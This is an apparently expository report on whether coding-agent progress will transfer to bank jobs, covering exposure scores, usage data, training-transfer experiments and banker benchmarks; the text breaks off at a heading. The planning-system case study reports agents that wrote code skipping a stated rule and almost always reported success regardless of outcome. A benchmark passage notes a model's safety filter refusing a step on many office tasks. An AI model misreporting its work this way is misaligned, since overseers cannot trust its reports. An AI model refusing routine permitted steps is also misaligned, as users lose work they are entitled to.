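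Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), a blog post by a software consultant, describes Grimm, a tool built by the hedge fund Situational Awareness. Grimm runs from two to more than a hundred copies of Claude, which can exchange messages. The consultant expects this way of working to change knowledge work in general. But Grimm is a coding tool, so its use at a hedge fund doesn't show that it helps anyone invest. The fund is also a client of the consultant and owns a large stake in Anthropic, which makes Claude.

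Haldar doubts that money alone can recreate the advantages coding had. The people who build AI models are programmers, so they use their own coding agents all day and notice the faults. Coding also had better training data, because programmers have put their code online, along with tutorials, reviews of each other's work and accounts of what went wrong. In most other fields, the important knowledge is in experts' heads, and they often can't put it into words.

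In finance, company filings are public and textbooks explain valuation in detail, but the records of how the work gets done are confidential and often contain clients' secrets. These records include the third draft of a merger model, the vice-president's comments on it, and the reason someone dropped a company from the comparison.

AI companies can try to get around this by licensing data and research that isn't free online, and by paying former bankers to write tasks with worked solutions. A licence to finished reports doesn't include the drafts and arguments behind them, so the commissioned material is probably more useful. Catalini and colleagues expect professionals to sell this kind of knowledge even though it trains their replacements, and call this the "Codifier's Curse". Haldar agrees that companies can extract expert knowledge, but says they must either be experts themselves or spend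 a long time with people who are.

Finance may also be behind because few developers have worked on it. Wang and colleagues matched 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, to the US government's list of occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American jobs. Management accounted for only 1.4% of the examples they mapped and legal work for 0.3%, although both fields are mostly digital. The tasks also rarely involved dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job.

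If neglect is the reason, other fields could catch up quickly once developers turn to them. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has just 220 tasks but covers nearly half of the work domains in the study, so broader testing needn't be very expensive. But Wang and colleagues think developers chose programming for "methodological convenience", since the tasks are easy to specify and the answers easy to verify. If so, developers neglected other fields partly because the work is difficult, at least to score. The study also counts only published benchmarks, and AI companies may have many private training tasks in finance.

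### Clients and rivals

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that agents can do the work and perhaps that banks will produce more of it. Whether anyone earns more also depends on clients and competitors.

A client with $5 million to invest may want a person to answer for the advice, particularly after a bad year. Even if an agent prepares everything the adviser says, the client may stay because of the adviser. Argenti's plans for Goldman are consistent with this. He expects the biggest gain to come from helping the staff who deal with clients, for example by preparing an answer before a client asks. Clients' trust in a person therefore limits how far agents can replace advisers more than how much agents can help them. This limit could weaken if clients get used to taking advice from AI elsewhere.

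In markets, an advantage disappears once everyone has it. Suppose a company's new filing shows that its shares, which trade at $100, are worth $102. The first fund to work this out can buy at $100 and make about $2 a share. If every fund has an agent that reads the filing in the same second, the price jumps to $102 before most of them can buy, so hardly any of them make money even though every agent worked perfectly. Software is different, because a program that handles a company's payroll is just as useful when a rival has one too.

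A fund may still have to buy the agent, because otherwise it would trade against people who have read the filing when it hasn't. Funds with private data or better judgement could keep an advantage for longer. But if one agent beats a market of slower traders in a test, a bank can infer little from that result about its profits once its rivals have the same agent.

### What each side predicts for the three jobs

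AI executives have mostly made predictions about office work as a whole. Newport recalls in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within twelve to eighteen months. Some have since softened their forecasts. Amodei now speaks of AI replacing large parts of jobs rather than whole ones, and Sam Altman of OpenAI is "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) argues that such predictions underestimate what other people's jobs involve. Predictions about individual jobs are mostly inferred from each side's premises.

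Both sides expect analysts' work to change first. O'Laughlin and colleagues see a huge risk to any work that involves gathering information and reformatting it into a chart, spreadsheet or presentation, which describes much of a junior banker's week. They would expect one analyst with several agents to do the work of a team. Sceptics expect quick first drafts followed by long checks, with people still choosing the assumptions and talking to company officials. Banks might hire fewer juniors in either case. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

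Optimists expect agents to watch markets day and night, test traders' ideas overnight and tell sales staff which clients an event affects. Sceptics expect agents to help traders mainly with records, reports and small custom tools. Newport found that small business owners were using AI in a similar way, to write quick programs for annoying problems. If the sceptics are right about competition, traders will soon need agents to keep up but won't earn much more for using them.

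For wealth managers, the disagreement is about how many clients one person can look after. In the Kitces survey, advisers spent about 9 hours a week in client meetings and 18 on preparation, analysis and follow-up. If agents halved the support work needed for each hour of meetings, an adviser could fit about 13.5 hours of meetings into the same 27 hours, an increase of 50%. An optimist would expect advisers to take on more clients or charge lower fees. A sceptic would point out that advisers have to find the extra clients and may spend the saved hours looking for them.

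## What share of tasks could be affected, and what share is

The best-known estimates of exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, are about half for each of analysts, traders and wealth managers. Records of actual AI use give lower figures for every broad group of occupations, but they miss much of the work inside banks.

### How researchers score a job

The usual method for estimating what share of tasks language models could affect comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). A team at OpenAI led the study, so a company that sells language models helped define the measure. The researchers took each job's tasks from the O*NET database and asked whether a language model could cut the time for each task by at least half without lowering the quality. Both people and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the tasks.

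A task gets the label E1 if a model can do this on its own, E2 if the model needs extra software built around it, and E0 if neither is enough. Summarising a public filing would probably be E1. Reconciling a trader's positions would probably be E2, because the model would need a connection to the bank's records.

Suppose a financial analyst has ten tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0. As Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, explain, there are three usual ways to combine the labels, which differ only in the credit they give to E2:

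| Measure | Credit for E2 | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | None | 3 ÷ 10 | 0.3 |
| β | Half | (3 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 | 0.5 |
| γ | Full | (3 + 4) ÷ 10 | 0.7 |

Most later work uses β. Its half credit is a convention, not an estimate of how likely anyone is to build the software. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) describes it as a choice that no data can settle.

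### Why 50% exposure is not 50% of hours

An analyst with a β exposure score of 0.5 may save less than half the week, and the saving depends on what software the bank has built. Suppose each of the ten tasks takes five hours, for a 50-hour week, and AI halves the time for every task it can speed up. If the bank has built no extra software, only the three E1 tasks get faster and the analyst saves 7.5 hours, or 15%. If the bank has built everything the E2 tasks need, those get faster too and the analyst saves 17.5 hours, or 35%.

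Real tasks don't take equal time either. If the three E1 tasks took only an hour each in a 50-hour week, a model alone would save an hour and a half, or 3%. Some researchers weight tasks by time or importance to account for this. The saving could also be larger than in these examples, because the time some tasks take may fall by much more than half.

The cut-off at one half can hide large gains. An agent that cut the time for every task by 40% would save 20 of the 50 hours, but every task would be E0 and the job's exposure would be zero. A five-hour valuation would also be E0 if an analyst still needed four hours to check the agent's work.

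A list of tasks also leaves out what connects them. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, point to tacit knowledge, relationships and the order of the work. They note a similar warning from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if tasks are a poor description of how people work.

### Where the headline percentages come from

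The most quoted figures come from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou and colleagues. The paper estimates that language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for about 80% of US workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19%. It also estimates that a model alone could significantly speed up about 15% of all tasks, and a model with added software between 47% and 56%.

A later version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science* in 2024, counts jobs. It estimates that a model alone could affect over half of the tasks in 1.8% of jobs, and that this share rises to just over 46% when current and likely future software is included. A reader looking for the share of jobs that are "half exposed" could therefore find 1.8%, 19% or 46% in the same line of research.

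Mouchel and colleagues, at MIT, recalculated the numbers in November 2026. They had seven models label 18,796 pairs of occupation and task again, using an updated description of what AI can do. The raters had to imagine an agent that can browse the web and use office software through the worker's own account, but has no special link to the company's internal data. The table gives the number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5. (It treats tasks that need image or video understanding like E2.)

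| Credit for E2 | 2023 scores | 2026 scores | 2026 scores, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

The adjusted column gives more weight to the models whose ratings best match what people use Claude for. With half credit, 27.7% of workers are above the line under the 2023 scores and 23.0% under the adjusted scores.

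The choice of credit matters less in the new scores because the newer models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the groups that need vision or extra software that doesn't exist yet, compared with 41.4% for GPT-4. Six of the seven newer models also gave the E1 label to more tasks than GPT-4 did. However, all seven are small models judging what much larger ones can do, and Mouchel and colleagues did not have outside experts validate the labels.

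Exposure scores can depend as much on which model rates the tasks as on the formula. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three newer models the 2023 instructions and the same tasks. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across the models, a 3.6-fold difference, and agreement on the labels fell as low as 57%. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, by one of the paper's authors, describes 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure", which is a different quantity from average exposure.

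According to Lund and colleagues, the models' ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, and least for purely physical or purely linguistic work. A junior analyst's written work may therefore be easier to rate consistently than a desk head's work.

### Scores for analysts, traders and wealth managers

Analysts and wealth managers belong to an official group called business and financial operations, which also includes accountants, event planners and human-resources specialists. This group scores 0.55 on Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index, up from 0.52 in 2023. Of the 22 groups, only this one and legal work had a higher score than in 2023. Traders aren't in this group because the official system classes them as sales workers.

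*GPTs are GPTs* scored each occupation, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) lists all the scores. Financial and investment analysts score 0.46, personal financial advisors 0.50, and securities and commodities sales agents (the category that includes traders) 0.60. Quantitative analysts, who build mathematical models for trading and risk, score 0.67, and data scientists score 0.75.

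Analysts score lowest of the three bank jobs, although both sides of the argument about finance expect their work to change first. This order is uncertain, because a few labels can reverse it. The analysts' score is 0.46, or 12 out of 26 possible points, with one point available per task. If the raters had labelled four more tasks E1 instead of E0, the score would be 0.62, slightly above the traders' 0.60. The raters disagree on up to 43% of labels, so they could easily differ on four of the 26 tasks.

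The wealth managers' 0.50 is hard to interpret for another reason. It could mean that AI can speed up all 21 of their tasks, but only with extra software. It could also mean that a model alone can speed up ten tasks, that it needs extra software to speed up one more, and that AI can't help enough with the other ten. A plain chatbot would be quite useful to a bank in the second case but not in the first.

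All these scores measure what AI can speed up now. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink instead ask how easily developers could train a model to do each task by reinforcement learning, which bears more directly on whether the gains from coding will transfer. They had a model rate every task from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, such as whether a computer can check the result and whether developers can simulate the setting. They converted the average to a scale from 0 to 100 and gave physical tasks an automatic zero. Computer and mathematical jobs average 56.1, office support 53.2, and business and financial operations 50.4.

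The gap of less than six points is less encouraging for finance than it looks, because the index gives all eight criteria equal weight. A task with the lowest possible score for verification and full marks for everything else still gets 87.5. Verification was one of the two criteria on which tasks scored lowest. The highest-scoring finance jobs are also fairly routine, with tax preparers at 70.9 and credit authorisers and clerks at 70.5.

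The tasks AI can speed up today may not be the ones developers can most easily train it to do alone. Across occupations, the training index has a correlation of 0.91 with β, but the correlation falls to 0.38 when Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave out physical tasks. Much of the apparent agreement comes from work such as bricklaying, which scores low on both measures.

### What people use AI for

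In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which compares the 2023 scores with records of how people use Claude. A task counts only if the 2023 raters thought AI could speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they work on with Claude get half. The measure then averages the tasks, weighting each by its share of working time.

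If, in the records, people hand one of the analyst's ten equally long tasks over to Claude and work with it on two others, observed exposure is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 10, or 20%, compared with a β of 50%. Part of such a gap arises because tasks on which people work with Claude count for only half. If people used Claude for every task in a job but always stayed involved, observed exposure would be only 50%.

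Anthropic puts theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33% for computer and mathematical jobs. The 94% depends heavily on how tasks and occupations are weighted. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* gives the same group a score of 0.74, but it weights every occupation equally, while Anthropic weights tasks by time and occupations by employment.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. Anthropic also names financial analysts among the most exposed occupations, despite their modest 2023 score. Thirty percent of workers have no observed exposure.

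Software still takes up far more of Claude's use than its share of jobs would suggest. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic puts computer and mathematical work at roughly 30% of Claude use and 4% of US jobs. (Wang and colleagues used a higher figure for jobs, 7.6%.)

In the report's figures for chat and Cowork (the version for general office tasks), which exclude Claude Code, code and technical work make up only about a sixth of what Claude produces. In work conversations, the most common outputs are documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%). Banks produce plenty of all three, but these figures don't show how much of the use comes from banks or whether the reports were any good.

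Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users and asked what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations. Regular users may well rate Claude highly, so the survey doesn't show which figure is more accurate. Those with at least 15 years of experience gave a share about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year, and many said that AI lacks the judgement and knowledge of context their jobs require. A new analyst and a managing director at a bank might therefore give quite different answers.

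Records from other companies support the broad pattern. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a study of Claude conversations and one of Microsoft's Copilot, which both found that use is concentrated in information work. But *Who Uses AI?* (2026) got conflicting results when it ran the same regression with exposure measures from several sources. The estimate was negative with Claude's consumer conversations from February 2026 and positive with survey data, and both results were statistically significant. A finding about "exposed" jobs from one company's users may therefore not hold for another's.

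### Why use is lower, and what the records miss

Some of the gap between exposure and use comes from real obstacles. Anthropic lists model limitations, legal constraints and the need for particular software and human checks. In a bank, all four can apply to the same task. A model may be able to summarise a client's holdings, but the bank still has to connect it to the account system, get approval to use the data and have an adviser check the summary.

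Companies may also have to change how they work before AI is much use to them. In Anthropic's interviews with companies, people said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Exposure scores don't account for this, because they are based on each job's current tasks.

The rest of the gap comes from usage that Anthropic's data don't include. The data cover only its own apps and the requests that companies' software sends directly to Anthropic, so they exclude banks that use a rival's model or reach Claude through another company's cloud service. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of lawyers who rely on specialised legal services, and the same applies to bankers who use an assistant inside the bank's own systems.

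Anthropic's count can also miss rare tasks, because it includes a task only if it appears at least 100 times (about 0.0025% of the traffic). Modelling a merger, which relatively few people do, is less likely to reach that threshold than writing emails.

The records can also overstate use by bankers, because they match conversations to tasks without identifying the user. Managers made up 23% of the people in Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions, since managers use Claude for many other things. Requests for investment advice make up a larger share of conversations at weekends, and quantitative trading is among the Claude Code uses that grow most on those days. Much of that probably comes from people managing their own money. Observed exposure excludes personal use, but it doesn't distinguish a bank's analysts from those at other companies, where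 most financial analysts work.

Finally, people often use AI for tasks that it doesn't make twice as fast. Mouchel and colleagues found that 12% to 24% of the tasks with recorded Claude use counted as unexposed, depending on the version of their index. Most of these tasks include some drafting or paperwork, but other parts of the task take more time. For example, a wealth manager might use Claude to write the follow-up letter after every client meeting and still spend just as long in the meetings.

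## Experiments on whether skill in code carries into other work

Researchers can test whether ability transfers by training a model on one kind of work and measuring what else improves. In recent experiments, a model trained on coding tasks got better at other technical work, and a model trained on office tasks got better at coding. Neither result shows that training on code makes a model better at finance. The closest test of that question found no gain, but it used small models that answered questions without tools.

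The idea that code helps with other tasks is older than coding agents. Ivanov and colleagues cite a study in which adding code to pre-training, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text, improved results on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%. They also cite CodeAct, an early agent that acted by running Python scripts and had a 20% higher success rate on non-coding tasks than agents that called tools in other ways. Developers now include plenty of code in pre-training, so the open question is what further coding practice adds.

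### Practice at coding tasks

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model that was already good at programming. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have an interest in showing that such data works. The model made one pass through 1,700 tasks written by experts. Of these, 1,000 required changing a real software project, and 700 required producing something by typing commands in a terminal.

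The model earned the share of the requested checks that its work passed, but it earned nothing if it broke a test of something that already worked. As a formula:

R = G × (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of checks on the requested change and Fⱼ is the score on check j, from 0 to 1. The gate G is 1 if every existing test still passes and 0 if any of them fails. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25. An attempt that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests earns zero. (The terminal tasks had no existing tests, so G was always 1.)

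Partial credit matters because the training method compares eight attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing when all eight earn the same reward. If only complete solutions earned a reward and the model solved a task one time in ten, all eight attempts would earn the same reward 43% of the time. With partial credit, an attempt that passes nine checks earns more than one that passes three. The gate keeps the model from breaking old features to add new ones.

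The bankers' rubrics have no such gate, but a bank could add one, for example by scoring a merger model zero if its balance sheet doesn't balance.

The table shows the share of tasks the model solved before and after training, with the 95% uncertainty range for each gain.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Before | After | Gain in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing issues in real projects | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
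| DeepSWE | Adding features to existing projects | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard terminal tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer terminal tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems over hours | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

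Three of the ranges include zero, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon is only four extra tasks out of 20. Together, though, the gains are very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Familiarity with the tests is also an unlikely explanation, because four of the benchmarks came out after Surge AI had collected the training data, and two ran in harnesses the model had never trained with. Still, this was one training run with one test run per benchmark, and results vary between runs. The untrained model scored 31.0% on DeepSWE's public leaderboard but 26.5% when Mehta and colleagues ran it themselves.

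They also read pairs of attempts at the same task, one from before training and one from after. Most of the untrained model's failures on DeepSWE were near-misses, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the model built almost everything but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it passed all 137. In other tasks, the untrained model tested only the cases its code already handled, deleted parts it had been told to keep, or checked its answer against its own wrong assumption. The trained model avoided these mistakes and took about a third fewer steps on DeepSWE.

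Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" and already had most of the knowledge it needed. All the pairs they read came from tasks that the model solved only after training, so the pairs illustrate the new habits but don't show how common those habits are.

Those habits would be useful in a bank, where an agent that missed one of a vice-president's 20 requests would also fail. But all six benchmarks test technical work, so the study doesn't show transfer to finance. A habit of finishing tasks helps only if the model already knows enough to do them. Kimi knew how to program before this training began, but it may know much less about banking.

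### Practice at office work

Surge AI had published the reverse experiment two months earlier in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks with spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

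After training, the model also ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts at coding tasks, up from 37.5%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code. Its behaviour changed in a similar way on a spreadsheet task that involved calculating yearly growth rates. The untrained model treated cells that held formulas instead of numbers as missing data and discarded them, while the trained model reopened the workbook to get the calculated values. A banking agent faces the same problem whenever it reads someone else's valuation model.

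*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports the same model's results on four more outside benchmarks. The gains ranged from 2.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2 to 9.6 on Toolathlon, which tests long tasks across many software tools. In an earlier round of testing, the model's score on Toolathlon's finance tasks rose from 25.0% to 35.1%. This suggests that training on office work may improve finance agents, but it doesn't show that training on code would.

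It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the office tasks themselves. Before the reinforcement learning, the model had learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and may have picked up general habits from them. The reward gave low-scoring attempts some credit for using tools and finishing normally, so the model may partly have learned to do those two things more often. Toolathlon also shares some of its tools with the training tasks. A second and third pass through the same tasks made the model worse, which suggests a developer would need many more tasks to improve it further. Training on an equal amount of software work might have improved the model's coding far more, but Ritchie and colleagues didn't train a comparison model to test this.

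Surge AI got a similar result when it trained another open model in a simulated customer-support company. The model's scores on three outside tests of tool use rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*).

### From code to general tools

Results from AI developers conflict on whether coding practice helps agents use other business tools. Liu, Mei and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that reinforcement learning on code and web search alone did not improve results on three benchmarks of general tool use, but training on 4,417 artificial tasks did. One task was to plan a three-day trip without repeating a hotel or restaurant, with a meal budget that depended on the price of the hotel.

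By contrast, the electronics company Xiaomi reports in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) that practice in about 120,000 coding environments also improved its model's results on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. DeepSeek lists only about 25,000 coding tasks for its model, so the amount of practice may explain part of the difference. The companies also started from different models.

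Neither company relied on coding practice alone. Xiaomi trained separate specialist models for search, coding, general tool use and mathematics and then trained one model to learn from all of them. If coding practice had been enough, Xiaomi could have skipped the other specialists.

Transfer can fail even between two kinds of programming. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, note that agents trained only to fix reported bugs don't reliably get better at writing tests or building code libraries. In their own experiments, practice transferred when it involved real reasoning, a search through the project and the same form of output as the final task. Practice at locating a bug helped if the agent had to write its plan into a file, but not if it only had to describe the plan in a message. By that standard, building a spreadsheet with scripts is fairly close to coding, but talking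 with a client is not.

The agents in *Hybrid-Gym* learned by copying successful attempts, and the training method can matter as much as the tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. The model either copied a larger model's worked solutions or learned through reinforcement learning with only the correct answers. They then gave each version four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. The average score rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement learning, though one test accounts for more than half of the rise. With copying, it fell to 29.0 or 21.1, depending on the kind of solutions copied.

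### Questions about finance, law and medicine

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested whether gains from reinforcement learning carry over to subjects closer to banking. They used 16 benchmarks, including questions on finance, law and medicine, to compare 18 existing models with their versions from before this training. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained about 11 points on mathematics and 6 on code. Their scores on the finance, law, medicine and fact-checking questions fell by 0.27 points on average, which is practically no change.

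Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in code and one in knowledge-heavy subjects. The copy trained on code got significantly worse at the knowledge-heavy questions. The researchers think this is because mathematics and code follow strict logical steps, while a legal or financial question may require weighing conflicting evidence from a long document.

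This is the most direct evidence against transfer to finance, but it has several weaknesses. The copy that practised knowledge-heavy problems also got worse at the knowledge-heavy tests, although it improved at mathematics. Coding practice may therefore have failed mainly because of the small model or the tests, rather than because of anything about code. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the Kimi model in the coding experiment has about a trillion. The average also combines several subjects, so it isn't a result for finance alone. The models only answered questions, whereas an agent in a bank could open the filing, run the calculation and check the total.

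*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that coding practice improved most other scores for a model that had already learned to follow instructions. For a model that hadn't, it could make the format of the answers so rigid that the scoring program couldn't read them. This is another reason to be cautious about any single result.

### A coding agent in a company's planning system

Banks need to know whether a coding agent can carry out business rules through the code it writes. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in Odoo, a planning system where companies record orders, stock, purchases and staff. They gave a coding agent a command line, a login, a few examples of Odoo's data and 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty, and did not train a model.

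In one scenario, one customer wants 40 office chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another wants 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The company must keep a gross margin of at least 25%, spend as little as possible on supplies and not raise its list price. Both budgets allow at most $300 a chair, so each chair can cost the company at most $225, or less if the list price is below $300. The agent has to find out what is in stock, decide what to build or buy, and enter linked orders in the system.

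An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on the first ten easy scenarios. As the number of decisions and constraints grew, it first found plans that obeyed the rules but cost too much, and then began to break the rules. GPT-5 made plans that were about as good or better, but scored lower because it made more mistakes in its commands to Odoo.

Ivanov and colleagues describe four types of failure:

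- **Shortcuts in code:** the agent understood a rule but wrote code that didn't implement it.
- **False beliefs about the business:** it assumed that water-damaged circuit boards must be in a fridge, searched for a fridge that didn't exist and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away.
- **Ignored rules:** it approved separate days of holiday under a policy that required consecutive days.
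- **Overconfidence:** it almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded.

The clearest shortcut came when an agent was told to buy only from American vendors. Odoo had a field for each vendor's country, but the agent's code counted a vendor as American if its name contained a word such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". That code would accept, for example, a Canadian company called Northern Timber and reject an Ohio company called Lakeside Steel. An agent choosing software companies for a valuation could make the same mistake by searching for "software" in their names.

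Odoo returns an error for a faulty command but not for a broken company policy, and the rule about American vendors was only in the agent's instructions. The code therefore ran, produced a list of vendors and let the purchase go through. The agent received no sign of the mistake, so it reported success.

Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training on code encourages this, because models learn to treat a job as done once the script runs and passes its tests. They didn't test that explanation. The hidden checks in Surge AI's coding experiment should discourage the habit, since code that runs but misses a requirement loses reward. But for bank work, someone would have to write a check for each of the bank's many rules.

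### Newer models on business software

Both models in the case study date from 2025 and are now old. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) comes closest to repeating the study. It presents ERP-Bench, a set of 300 harder tasks in the same planning system. Rana and Ivanov tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents followed all the rules in 25.9% of trials and found the best possible plan in 17.4%.

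ERP-Bench is also stricter, since an agent that breaks any rule loses all credit for the quality of its plan. The averages include agents that worked by clicking on the screen, some of which scored zero in every trial, so the best coding agents probably did better than the averages. On harder tasks, the models still tended to break explicit rules rather than just choose more expensive plans.

Long lists of rules are hard to follow in large part because the probabilities of following each rule multiply. If an agent follows each rule with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it follows all n rules with probability pⁿ.

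| Chance of following each rule | 2 rules | 5 rules | 50 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 8% |
| 97% | 94% | 86% | 22% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 61% |

Ivanov and Rana say in *ERP-Bench* that each task has more than 50 business rules. If each task had exactly 50 and mistakes were independent, a success rate of 25.9% would mean that the agents followed each rule about 97% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real mistakes tend to cluster. But an agent can look very reliable on a short request and still fail most long ones.

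Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* includes more recent models. Zapier sells software that automates office work, and its benchmark checks whether the business records are correct when the agent finishes. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% across 657 tasks, but another Claude model, Opus 5, substituted for it on about 40% of them because Fable's safety filter had refused a step. The tasks differ from the planning-system tasks, so the score can't show how much models have improved since the case study. It also doesn't show whether agents that failed had reported success, because the benchmark checks only the final records.

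## Tests of agents on analysts' work

The best AI agents now get about 70% of short analyst tasks right. When agents have to build a complete financial model from scratch, the best one meets professional standards only 16% of the time. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the agent has to produce and the standard for passing.

### Whole assignments from a deal team

BankerToolBench, released in April 2026, is one of the most detailed tests of a junior investment banker's work. Of the 502 bankers who contributed, 330 answered survey or interview questions about what juniors do and which tasks are worth most. The other 172 built the 100 tasks. Lau and colleagues asked them to recreate jobs they had done at their own banks. At least four bankers worked on each task, and the longest task took a banker 21 hours.

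Mergers and acquisitions account for 62% of the tasks. The agent gets a request in a senior banker's words, along with a folder of files, a market-data service and a database of company filings. It must return finished files, such as a workbook and a slide deck whose numbers agree. The test leaves out confidential deal information and the rounds of comments from colleagues that shape real work.

Lau and colleagues ran nine models in the same harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first with 58.1 points out of 100, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 29.4. The agents were fast and cheap. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, took about 12 minutes and cost about $2 per task.

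### From a score to usable work

BankerToolBench scores work by the weighted share of rubric criteria it passes, with weights from 1 to 10. Suppose a rubric has 20 critical criteria (weight 10), 40 major (weight 5), 30 minor (weight 3) and 60 nice to have (weight 1), for a total weight of 550. A valuation that gets everything right except one critical figure, such as the price per share, would score 540 ÷ 550, or 98%, even though no banker could send it to a client.

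On a stricter measure, GPT-5.4 passed every critical criterion in only 2% of tasks. Lau and colleagues also had 21 bankers rate work by GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 according to how close it came to something they would send to their own boss. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* gives the results:

| Bankers' rating | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| Sendable as it stands | 0% |
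| Needs light edits | 13% |
| Needs moderate edits | 19% |
| Needs major rework | 41% |
| Unusable | 27% |

Lau and colleagues counted the top two ratings as acceptable and found that a rubric score of 80 was the cut-off that best predicted them. GPT-5.4 scored above 80 on 16% of tasks, which is the benchmark's headline pass rate. The cut-off is only a rough guide to what bankers accept. Work above it was 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as work below it. If about one in eight of the rated pieces scored above 80, roughly the average for the two models, bankers accepted about a third of the pieces above the cut-off and a tenth of those below it. Another banker's rating was not a much better guide, since a piece that one banker accepted was 3.68 times as likely to satisfy a second.

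GPT-5.4 scored above 80 on all three attempts in 13% of tasks. If every attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, it would have succeeded three times in a row on only 0.4% of tasks. The agent therefore tended to succeed or fail at the same tasks each time. A bank could find out which jobs the agent does reliably and delegate only those.

Even so, bankers said they would build on the agent's output in 69% of cases instead of starting from scratch. Suppose briefing and checking take two hours in total, as in the earlier example, and repairs take half an hour for light edits, 1.5 hours for moderate edits, three hours for major rework and five hours for unusable work. The average task would then take about 4.9 hours, roughly as long as doing it without these models.

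The 0% also needs a human comparison, because senior bankers often send back junior analysts' first drafts too. Rating those drafts in the same way would show how far behind the agents were.

### Models built from scratch

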